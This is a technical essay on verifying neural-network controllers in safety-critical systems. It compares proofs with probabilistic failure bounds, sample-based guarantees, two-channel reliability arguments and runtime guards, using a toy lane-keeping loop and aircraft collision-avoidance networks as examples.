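A proof can exclude only the states that somebody listed as unsafe. For Clavière and colleagues, a pass at 510 feet counts as safe, and so does a turn that avoids the intruder but heads towards a mountain or a third aircraft.

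In the small loop, suppose the wheels cross the lane marking when |x| reaches 0.8 rather than 1. The largest tolerable push then falls to 0.4, and the wind exceeds that 2.3 times an hour.

The record of conventional aviation suggests that such errors matter more than mistakes in checking the software. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace all the system failures behind such accidents to the requirements themselves, or to earlier steps such as describing the environment and identifying hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The designers had not properly dealt with the failure of a single sensor. A correct proof that the software met its requirements would not have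 prevented the crashes.

This record covers ordinary software that engineers reviewed and tested slowly and at great expense. Bloomfield and Rushby expect verification to be harder for learned components, because nobody understands in detail how these components work.

### Neither result implies the other

If all of the proof's assumptions are certain to hold, the failure probability is zero, which is below any failure-rate target, whether 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹². Without that certainty, the proof doesn't imply any failure rate, as the example of the loop in a steady wind shows.

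A system can also meet its failure-rate target when no proof is possible. If random wind follows a normal distribution, its pushes can be any size, so a large enough one could move the small loop out of its lane, but the loop still meets the target easily.

For the same reason, a counterexample doesn't show that a system misses its target. Bak and Tran's simulated failure rate for aircraft losing vertical separation is five times the limit if an encounter occurs every ten flight hours, but about half the limit, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, if one occurs every 100 hours. With both aircraft at the same altitude, even one encounter per 100 hours gives a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. These figures assume that real encounters resemble the simulated ones. Counterexamples exist in all three cases, but whether the system misses its target depends on how often aircraft meet and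 in what positions.

### Explicit assumptions

Defenders of proofs can reply that much of a proof's value lies in listing its assumptions. Engineers can measure the wind, test the actuators and time the computer separately, and learn from each result what to improve. A failure rate from testing also relies on the assumption that future operation will resemble the tests, but it gives engineers much less indication of what would make it invalid. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls it crucial to make model assumptions explicit, because systems can fail when those assumptions don't hold in practice.

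A vehicle can also check some assumptions while it operates. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes work by Mitsch and colleagues, who proved that a ground robot avoids obstacles and then added monitors that check for mismatches between the model and the real world. In the small loop, the vehicle can calculate each push from two successive positions and the command between them. If it is near the centre when a push exceeds 0.5, it usually has time to react.

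This reply is strongest for wind, speed and timing, which instruments can measure. It is weaker for cameras, because the car needs a second way to measure any distance it estimates from an image, and *Science of Safe AI* notes that monitors often lack a correct answer to compare with. The reply does not cover hazards the designers forgot, because no instrument can detect that omission.

Bensalem and colleagues go further and consider absolute guarantees infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. For complex systems with learned components, they prefer a "probabilistic" view of safety to a "binary" one, in which engineers find the exact boundary of safe operation. They propose guarantees of the form "the error is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ", and acknowledge that these are weaker than a proof that failure can't happen. The workshop report adds that such guarantees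 can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the distribution of inputs. It also records a concern that worst-case analysis could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

### Proposals for AI with guaranteed safety

A similar dispute concerns much more general AI systems. "Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of proposals that aim for a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's behaviour. They have three main parts: a formal specification of safety, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

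Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this proposal as more rigorous than most work on AI safety but find it incomplete. They divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and argue that the proposal addresses only three: describing the environment, stating the safety requirements and verifying the system. It doesn't explicitly cover the steps they consider most difficult and error-prone, which are identifying hazards, checking that the requirements deal with them, and making the overall case for safety, though they accept that it may include these implicitly. The gap is wider for a general-purpose model, because its developers often don't know where people will use it.

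The proposal's defenders can answer that a quantitative guarantee doesn't need hard limits. A world model can assign a probability to each gust instead of excluding the large ones, and the verifier can then calculate how likely a failure is. Somebody still has to justify those probabilities, including the ones for gusts nobody has yet recorded.

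## Computing failure probabilities instead of yes or no

For the small loop in random wind, the proof for pushes up to 0.5 gives a loose bound on the failure rate, 0.02 per hour, because the bound counts every stronger push as a departure from the lane. A calculation that uses the probability of every push can give a much lower figure.

The small loop is simple enough to solve exactly, which provides a figure to check other methods against. If the vehicle starts at the centre, its position is a sum of past pushes:

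x(k) = w(k−1) + 0.5w(k−2) + 0.25w(k−3) + …

If the pushes are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then x is also normally distributed, and its variance approaches σ²(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4σ²/3. For σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of x is 0.115, so each edge of the lane is 8.66 standard deviations from the centre. The probability that x is outside the lane at any one update is 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. With 36,000 updates per hour, this gives about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ departures per hour, far below a target of 10⁻⁹.

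Larger networks and nonlinear plants have no such formula, so researchers divide the state space into cells, search for a function that bounds the probability, or work from samples.

### Dividing the state space into cells

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, divide the states into boxes called cells. For each cell c, a network verifier finds the set A(c) of commands the network could give somewhere in the cell. The plant model lists the possible random outcomes, such as gusts of different strengths, and gives outcome i the probability pᵢ. Let Cᵢ(c, a) be the set of cells the plant could move to from c under command a and outcome i.

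Write P(c, k) for a bound on the probability of failing within k updates from any state in c. It equals 1 if c overlaps the unsafe set. For every other cell, P(c, 0) = 0 and

P(c, k) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ × [max over c′ in Cᵢ(c, a) of P(c′, k−1)]

The two maxima assume the most dangerous command the network might give in the cell and the most dangerous cell the plant might land in, so only the gusts are still treated as random. The computed failure probability is therefore never below the model's true value, but it can be far above it.

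Suppose the air around the small loop's vehicle is nearly always still, but each update has a 0.001 probability of a push of 0.6 to the left and the same probability of an equal push to the right. The lane is divided into an inner cell, where |x| is at most 0.4, and an outer cell. A push from the inner cell takes the vehicle no further than the outer cell. An outward push from the outer cell can take it to 1.1, so the recursion counts every such push as a failure. With no push, a vehicle in the outer cell may end up in either cell, and the recursion assumes the outer one. If the vehicle starts in the inner cell, the bound after ten updates is about 9 × 10⁻⁵.

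The vehicle actually needs at least three pushes to leave the lane from there. If we split the outer cell at 0.8, one push takes the vehicle into the middle cell, a second into the outer cell, and only a third out of the lane. This one well-placed boundary lowers the bound by a factor of more than 5,000, to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is almost exactly the true value.

### Bounds for aircraft

Katz and colleagues applied the method to nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, loosely modelled on the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. An encounter begins 40 seconds before the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. It ends in failure if they are less than 100 feet apart vertically at that point. Each second, the intruder accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or keeps its vertical speed, with equal probability. The pilot responds to each advisory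 a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

They began with a simplified version in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. Cells fitted only to the boundaries between the network's decisions gave a failure bound of 1, which is useless. Next, they also split any cell whose possible next cells had very different failure probabilities. With 12 million cells, the bound fell to 0.0268.

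The full analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. From every starting state, the probability of a near collision is at most 0.0605. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound is 0.0473 and stays close to estimates from simulation, so much of the figure probably reflects the model's unreliable pilot rather than loose bounds. If an aircraft had one such encounter every 100 flight hours, the 0.0605 bound would allow up to about 6 × 10⁻⁴ near collisions per hour, roughly 600,000 times a target of 10⁻⁹.

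The analysis also exposed an error in how the networks had been generated, which Katz and colleagues say would otherwise have been easy to miss. But the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so they don't expect the method to work for controllers that steer from images.

### Bounds for faulty actuators and random controllers

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar recursion but build cells only for states the system can reach from its starting states. The randomness comes from the actuators, which carry out each command twice with probability 0.2. Analysing seven steps took about 50 minutes for a pendulum and 30 minutes for a cart-pole. Each starting region gets its own upper bound on the failure probability. For some of the pendulum's starting regions the bound is zero, so no sequence of these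 faults can cause a failure from there within seven steps.

Their follow-up, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), covers networks that choose their commands at random. Because the probability of a command varies within a cell, the method stores a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each transition. The resulting model is an *interval Markov decision process*.

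| Problem | Steps | Failure bound | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb-or-descend advisories (Katz and colleagues) | 40 | 0.0605 | 10 days |
| Bouncing ball (2022 follow-up) | 20 | 0 | 33 minutes |
| Cruise control, best settings (2022 follow-up) | 7 | 0.031 | 152 minutes |
| Cruise control, worst settings (2022 follow-up) | 7 | 0.62 | 29 minutes |
| Inverted pendulum (2022 follow-up) | 6 | 0.057 | 69 minutes |

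The two cruise-control rows describe the same problem with different cell shapes and splitting rules, so most of the 0.62 is overestimation. Even 0.031 is far above an aviation target. At ten updates a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows a failure probability of 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ over seven updates, which is more than a hundred billion times smaller than 0.031.

The time horizon matters as much as the bound. In the cruise-control problem, the following car may start 3 metres behind the leader and 4 metres per second faster, and it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It needs a gap of 8 metres to match the leader's speed, so no controller can prevent a crash from that start. The bound is presumably low only because the analysis covers seven steps, which end before the crash.

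*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the need for a known model. It builds an interval model from noisy observations of the plant and a limit on how sharply the plant's behaviour can change between neighbouring states. Its guarantee holds with a confidence chosen in advance. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe when its input is random, but for a single decision rather than a control loop.

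### Probabilistic barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can bound a probability without dividing the future into steps. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, give conditions that, after rescaling, require a function B with

B(x) ≥ 0 for every state

B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state

E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) + c for every state x

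where E is the average over the random disturbance. Then

P(failure within N updates) ≤ B(x(0)) + cN

This follows from averaging B over many runs, each of which stops when it fails. B rises by at most c per update on average, so its average after N updates is at most B(x(0)) + cN. B is at least 1 where a run fails and is never negative, so the share of failed runs can't exceed that average.

If c = 0, B is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. For example, a gambler's money in a fair casino is a supermartingale, and a gambler who starts with one dollar and never borrows has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a hundred dollars.

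For the small loop to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, 36,000c must stay below 10⁻⁹, so c must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. B(x(0)) must also be very small. The obvious choice, B(x) = x², does not meet the target. Its expected next value is 0.25x² + σ², so c = σ² = 0.01, and the bound on the failure probability reaches 1 after ten seconds.

A much steeper function works:

B(x) = e^(35(x² − 1))

It equals 1 at the edges of the lane and 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the centre. For σ = 0.1 its expected next value is

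1.83 × e^(29.2x² − 35)

This exceeds B(x) by at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, at |x| ≈ 0.27. Over an hour the bound is 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is about 330 times the true rate but still low enough to prove that the loop meets the target.

### Finding and checking the function

For most systems nobody can guess such a function, so researchers train a neural network to act as B and then verify it. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) alternate between training B on sampled states and using a logic solver to search all states for violations, which they add to the training data. In one of their examples, networks with more neurons follow the true failure probability more closely than any straight-line function can.

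Very small probabilities make the check difficult. Zhi and colleagues check the third condition on a grid of states and add a margin, proportional to the grid spacing, to cover the states in between. The margin can't be much larger than c, because at the state where B is lowest, B's expected next value can't be any lower. With a uniform grid and c = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, the small loop would need about 10¹⁴ grid points for its single state variable. A check that used smaller margins where B is nearly flat would need far fewer points.

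*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) reduces this difficulty by using the logarithm of the certificate, which varies much less steeply. It reports verified probabilities of up to 99.9999% for reaching a goal safely, or a failure bound as low as 10⁻⁶ per run. That is far below the non-zero bounds in the table above, but if a run lasted an hour, it would still be a thousand times too high for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a continuous-time version with a failure bound of 1/β, where β is a constant in the certificate, so β must be at least a billion to meet the same target.

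Zhi and colleagues tested their method on four standard problems with random sensor errors. For a cart-pole with errors of up to 0.01 in each measurement, they proved that the system never fails. With errors of up to 0.03, they found no such proof and computed probabilities instead. Their plots show averages over 10,000 starting states, which is a weakness for safety because a good average can include a few starting states with poor bounds.

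### Over unlimited time

The lower bounds on the probability of staying safe forever approached zero as the noise increased. The method may not be at fault. In the small loop with normally distributed wind, a push above 2 takes the vehicle out of its lane from any position. Such a push is extremely unlikely, but it has the same probability p at every update. The chance of avoiding one for N updates is (1 − p)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows, so the vehicle is certain to leave its lane eventually, whether σ is 0.1 or 0.13.

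*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that if disturbances have a hard limit and every disturbance up to that limit can occur, a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if the safe region contains a set that no permitted disturbance can push it out of. In the small loop, such a set exists for disturbances up to 0.5. If the limit is 0.51, the loop is certain to fail eventually, however rarely disturbances come near that limit.

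For an unbounded disturbance, the useful measure is the time to failure. The small loop's vehicle stays in its lane for about 670 million years on average when σ = 0.1, and for about 117 years when σ = 0.13.

### Bounds from samples

Computing failure probabilities with cells or barrier certificates requires a probability distribution for the disturbance. If the distribution is unknown, an engineer can record samples of the disturbance. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) looks for a barrier function that passes its test for every recorded disturbance, then bounds the probability that the function fails the test for a new disturbance. One of the tools it uses is the *scenario approach*, which replaces a requirement on all possible disturbances with a requirement on the recorded ones.

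The simplest case has a condition fixed in advance, such as |w| ≤ 0.5, and the rule for failure-free test hours carries over to recorded pushes. To show with confidence 1 − δ that a push violates the condition with probability below ε, the engineer needs n pushes without a violation, where

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

If the engineer chooses the function after seeing the data, n must be larger, because a flexible function can fit the recorded pushes by chance. The required n grows with the number of adjustable parameters.

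An hour of wind data contains 36,000 pushes. If none exceeds 0.5, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one push in 12,000 will. This gives a failure bound of 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the next second of driving, but it allows an expected three violations over the next hour, so it gives no useful bound for that period. Meeting a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires the probability ε that a push exceeds 0.5 to be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, and showing this again takes three billion hours of wind data.

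*Conformal prediction* avoids modelling the disturbance by scoring whole runs, for example by the largest |x| in each. If n past runs and one new run all come from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the worst, so the new run exceeds all n past runs with probability at most 1/(n + 1). This holds for any network and any plant. But a bound of 10⁻⁹ requires a billion runs, and for an hourly target each run must last an hour.

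### What the confidence level means

These guarantees contain two probabilities. ε bounds the probability of failure in future operation, and the confidence 1 − δ accounts for the chance that the recorded data are unrepresentative. If many teams each recorded fresh data and followed the same procedure, at most a fraction δ of them would issue a false certificate. The confidence is not the probability that a particular certified system is safe.

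The distinction matters if the procedure rarely succeeds. In the two papers by Wu and their co-authors, δ limits the chance that the procedure accepts *and* the guarantee is false. If δ is 1% and the procedure accepts only 2% of the time, up to half of all accepted certificates could be wrong, and in those cases ε does not limit the failure rate. Making δ much smaller takes relatively few extra samples, because the number of samples n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Going from 95% confidence to 1 − 10⁻⁹ takes seven times as many samples, whereas making ε a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times as many.

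Sampling also misses events too rare to have occurred in the samples. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that, in general, no amount of sampling alone can certify that an unknown random system reaches its goal with probability one. Certification becomes possible if the engineer knows a minimum probability for every possible transition. Wind has no such minimum, because stronger gusts can be arbitrarily rare.

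### Extrapolating from a fitted curve

An engineer can save samples by assuming a shape for the distribution. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems to limits such as 10⁻⁹ this way. Their method varies an input at random, records the network's highest score for a wrong answer each time, and tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if they don't. It then calculates the probability of a failure from the fitted curve. Their example is a car's emergency-braking camera, but they don't report a measured failure rate for a real system.

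The test for normality is weakest in the tail of the distribution, which determines small failure probabilities. A thousand samples rarely reach much beyond three standard deviations, while a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six. Levy and Perl accept that the guarantee doesn't hold if the scores aren't normal, but point out that the estimates came within 1% of exact counts on the ACAS Xu networks. An error of that size would be ten million times a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

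Extending the results from single inputs to a whole category of inputs is a further obstacle. This step averages the results over a sample of inputs and applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can be from the true average. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, this requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs.

### The small loop's sensitivity to the wind

The small loop shows how much a fitted curve can hide. Here the network, the plant and the calculation are all exact, and only the standard deviation of the wind changes:

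| σ | Departures per hour | Average time to a departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 670 million years |
| 0.114 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 years |
| 0.13 | 10⁻⁶ | 117 years |
| 0.15 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 months |

Underestimating the noise by 14% is enough to miss the target. Increasing σ from 0.1 to 0.13 raises the failure rate by almost seven orders of magnitude. At σ = 0.13, the barrier certificate that worked for σ = 0.1 gives no bound on the failure rate, because the expected next value of e^(35(x² − 1)) is infinite. The best function of the same form gives a bound of about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

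Measuring σ is easy if the wind never changes. One minute of data contains 600 pushes, enough to estimate σ to within about 3%. But if σ is 0.1 in most hours and 0.13 in one hour out of a thousand, the windier hours raise the average failure rate to about 10⁻⁹, nearly 6,000 times the rate in the calmer hours.

The pushes may also be less independent than the model assumes. A real gust usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so one push to the left makes another more likely. If σ stays at 0.1 but each push has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the vehicle leaves its lane 7 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, about four million times as often as with independent pushes. An analyst who notices the correlation can include it by making the wind part of the state.

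The far tail of the wind distribution is the hardest part to check. Suppose that one push in ten billion is a gust strong enough to throw the vehicle out of its lane from any position. These gusts alone would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. An engineer would have to record the wind for about 32 years, on average, to see one.

A computed failure probability, unlike a yes-or-no proof, can be compared directly with a failure-rate target. It also doesn't have to count every push above a limit as a crash, which for the small loop lowers the figure from 0.02 to 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ failures per hour. But nearly all of that reduction comes from the assumed shape of the wind's distribution beyond five standard deviations, where an hour of recording usually contains no data.

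## Combining a proof with operating experience and guards

Engineers can use a proof as evidence that a component has no dangerous fault, and combine it with operating experience or with a second component that can take over. This is a more modest use of the proof than calculating a failure rate from a model of the wind.

### Possible perfection

An assessor can't be certain that a proof covers everything that matters, but might be 99% confident that it does. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby turn such confidence into a reliability figure. They call a component *perfect* if it will never have a safety-critical failure, however long it operates. A component is "possibly perfect" if it is simple enough, and engineers have analysed it thoroughly enough, to make perfection plausible. The assessor's remaining doubt is the probability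 that the component is imperfect.

A valid proof, along with testing and reviews, is a reason to assign a low probability that a component is imperfect in this sense. The probability isn't zero, because the specification behind the proof may be wrong.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software had no faults. A second, hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down. It does much less, and its design is simple enough that engineers might have claimed it has no faults.

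### Two channels

The complex system is channel A and the simple one is channel B. Either can make the reactor safe, so the whole system fails only if both fail. Multiplying their failure rates would usually underestimate the failure rate of the whole system, because diverse systems tend to fail on the same difficult demands.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether B is imperfect instead of how often it fails. The system can't fail on a demand unless A fails and B is imperfect, so

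P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The inequality pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that A fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect because imperfection is a property of B's whole design. A difficult demand can make both channels fail at once, but it doesn't change whether B's design contains a fault. If the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore gives no further information about whether B is perfect.

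In practice assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their doubts may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, which B shares. Littlewood and Rushby therefore reserve a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assume that the system is certain to fail if there is one. Slightly simplified, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

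In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, A fails once in 1,000 demands, and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand.

If a collision-avoidance system achieved this figure and met an intruder once every 100 flight hours, it would fail up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, 200 times the target of 10⁻⁹. Better channels would not be enough to meet the target, because C alone contributes 10⁻⁷ per hour. C is hard to reduce because British assessors often reject any claim below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Rushby leave open whether this is a good reason to distrust more ambitious claims or a sign that their treatment of linked doubts is too crude.

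They also describe a method, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that needs no assumption about how the doubts are linked. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

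A controller runs continuously, so its failure rate is measured per hour. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* shows that the same multiplication works for hourly rates. If A fails once in 10,000 hours and B has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The paper applies this only to missed deadlines, where engineers can analyse B's simple code to find its longest possible running time.

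### Learning from a failure-free past

*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines prior confidence that a system is perfect with a record of failure-free operation. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, which assessors rarely have the data to justify. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) requires only the prior confidence θ that the system is perfect, and assumes the worst case for the rest of the distribution.

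Suppose a system has run for T hours without failing. If it is imperfect, it fails at some unknown rate λ, and its chance of surviving T hours is y = e^(−λT). The probability that it survives another T hours is

R = (θ + (1 − θ)y²) / (θ + (1 − θ)y)

The denominator is the probability of surviving the first period, and the numerator is the probability of surviving both. If λ is very small, y is near 1 and even an imperfect system will probably survive. If λ is large, y is near 0, and an imperfect system would almost certainly have failed already. R is close to 1 in both cases, so the worst case lies between them. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives

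(1 − θ)y² + 2θy − θ = 0

y = √θ/(1 + √θ)

Substituting this value back gives the smallest possible R:

R = 2√θ/(1 + √θ)

For θ = 0.9, R is 0.974, so a system with a 90% prior probability of being perfect and a failure-free past has at least a 97.4% chance of surviving an equally long future, whatever its failure rate if it is imperfect. With no prior evidence, Littlewood allowed only an even chance. The worst-case failure rate for θ = 0.9 is 0.72/T, which is low enough that a faulty system could have survived so far by luck. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the remaining 10% over many possible failure rates can't give a lower chance of survival.

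The result depends on the prior confidence and on how far ahead the prediction reaches. The same calculation gives these minimum chances of survival:

| Future period compared with failure-free past | θ = 50% | θ = 90% | θ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| Equally long | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Ten times as long | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |

For a very long future, the guaranteed chance falls back to θ, and the operating record no longer helps.

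A similar calculation bounds the expected failure rate in the next hour. With θ = 0.9, the rate is at most about 0.039/T after T failure-free hours, so reaching 10⁻⁹ takes 39 million hours. With θ = 0.99, it takes 3.7 million. Testing alone takes three billion hours to show the same limit with 95% confidence. An expected rate is not quite the same measure as a 95% limit, but the reduction in hours is large, and nearly all of it comes from the prior confidence.

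Assuming the worst also avoids the common mistake of treating an imperfect system's failure probability per demand as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. That assumption is too optimistic, although it looks pessimistic because the average is one failure in two demands. After 1,000 demands without a failure and with θ = 0.9, it gives a 99.994% chance of surviving another 1,000, compared with 97.4% in the true worst case. Nearly all the imperfect systems it assumes would have failed within the first 1,000 demands, so the assessor takes the failure-free record as much stronger evidence than it is.

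A single failure reduces confidence in perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic, because a company whose supposedly fault-free product fails will normally withdraw it and look for the fault. The repaired version is a new product that needs a new prior.

### Starting with a small fleet

Few developers can collect millions of hours before they sell anything. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an alternative called *bootstrapping*. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year. If assessors are 95% confident that it has no dangerous fault, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that 10,000 failure-free test hours are enough to begin. Each year of safe operation then supports flying more hours the next year.

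This argument depends heavily on the prior. Under the formula, the guaranteed chance of surviving the first 100,000 hours is 96.4%, only slightly more than the 95% that the prior gives without any testing. The remaining 3.6% chance of failure averages 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, 360 times the usual target. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the first users face more risk than later ones, but consider the risk acceptable at every stage.

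### Prior confidence in a neural network

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles, using knowledge from before road testing to reduce the number of test miles needed. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to neural networks. Their prior can be confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, rather than confidence that it is zero.

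They illustrate this with a network that classifies inputs. A verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance of each known example. If the correct answer also stays the same there, the network can fail only outside these regions. If all inputs are equally likely, ε is the share of inputs outside the regions. The remaining doubt, 1 − θ, covers the chance that the verifier has a bug or that the correct answer changes inside a region.

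For the ACAS Xu analysis with 90.3% coverage, this would give ε = 0.097, but only if encounters were spread evenly over the grid. Zhao and colleagues assume an even spread only for illustration, and note that changes in operating conditions are a major problem for any argument from operating experience. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses part of this problem by estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

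Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for the prior. A company may have built similar products by the same process and seen them all run for years without trouble. It may also know from experience what share of faults its checks usually catch. Neither source is available for most neural-network controllers, because so few have been in long service. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, formally verified channels, but they admit that even there nobody has experience assigning such numbers.

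A reachability proof can supply some of the missing confidence, but on its own it can't justify more confidence in perfection than the assessor has in its assumptions. The small loop is perfect only if the vehicle never leaves its lane in service, and the proof guarantees this only while every push from the wind stays within 0.5. In the normally distributed wind used earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a push exceeds that limit about once every two days. Although the proof is correct, the assessor should therefore have almost no confidence that the assumption will hold over any long period.

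No controller is strictly perfect in that wind, because a large enough gust would defeat any of them. But the failure probability doesn't have to be exactly zero. *Modeling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the two-channel argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is practically zero. The small loop would qualify at 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ departures per hour, but that figure comes from the assumed wind distribution, not from the proof.

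The early ACAS Xu networks are certainly imperfect, because Bak and Tran replayed collisions on them. Bensalem, Zhao and colleagues write that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that a possibly perfect model seems unlikely in any real application. Small controllers with few inputs may be an exception, because tools can check every command they could give. Large vision networks are much less likely to be exceptions.

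### A guard for the small loop

The possible-perfection argument suits a component much simpler than the network, such as a *guard*, which checks the network's behaviour while the system runs and can override it. The best-known arrangement, the *simplex architecture*, pairs a complex main component with a simple fallback that engineers can verify.

A proved region can serve as the condition for switching between them. Suppose a large, unverified network now steers the small loop's vehicle, and the old controller, u = −x, is the fallback. The fallback keeps the vehicle in its lane from any position between −1 and 1 if |w| is at most 0.5. At each update the guard adds half of the network's proposed command to the position. It lets the command through if

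|x + 0.5u| ≤ 0.5

and otherwise sends −x. An accepted command leaves room for a push of 0.5. The fallback does too, since it halves x, which is at most 1. The vehicle therefore stays in its lane whatever the network does.

At x = 0.6, for example, a command of −0.3 would move the vehicle to 0.45, so the guard lets it through. A command of 0.4 would move the vehicle to 0.8, so the guard sends −0.6 instead, which keeps the vehicle within 0.8 of the centre even after a push of 0.5. The guard also handles the hardware fault that makes the network compute |x| instead of −x, as long as the guard runs on a separate computer. Without wind, the vehicle then never gets more than 0.5 from the centre.

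This proof needs no bounds on the network and no splitting, and it remains valid if developers retrain the network or replace it with a much larger one. It is also very simple, which makes it easy to defend a low probability of imperfection for the guard's logic.

The proof still assumes that no push exceeds 0.5, and the guard protects less well against larger pushes than the fallback alone would. The worst network would steer as close to one edge as the guard permits, aiming for 0.5 every time. Any push above 0.5 in that direction would then take the vehicle out of its lane, and such a push occurs about once in 97 hours. The fallback alone would keep the vehicle in its lane for 670 million years on average. A stricter guard would reduce the risk but override the network more often, and the network is presumably there because it drives better than the fallback.

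### Checking assumptions during operation

A monitor can also check for signs that an assumption is failing before anything dangerous happens. Bloomfield and Rushby call such measurements *safety performance indicators*. Their example is a self-driving car that should stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. Coming closer isn't an accident, but a car that does it often may have dirty sensors, and if the whole fleet does it often, the design may be flawed.

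In the small loop, the vehicle could count pushes above 0.3. The count should be about 97 per hour if the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 760 per hour if it rises to 0.13. That rise in standard deviation multiplies the fallback's failure rate by several million, but a few minutes of counting would reveal it. Counting can't reveal gusts too rare to have occurred yet, so the far tail of the wind distribution remains an assumption.

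### A safety net for collision avoidance

A *safety net*, the list of corrections that makes a collision-avoidance network match its lookup table, is also a guard. In flight, the system searches this list first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS X systems.

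| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of correction list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per decision on a processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

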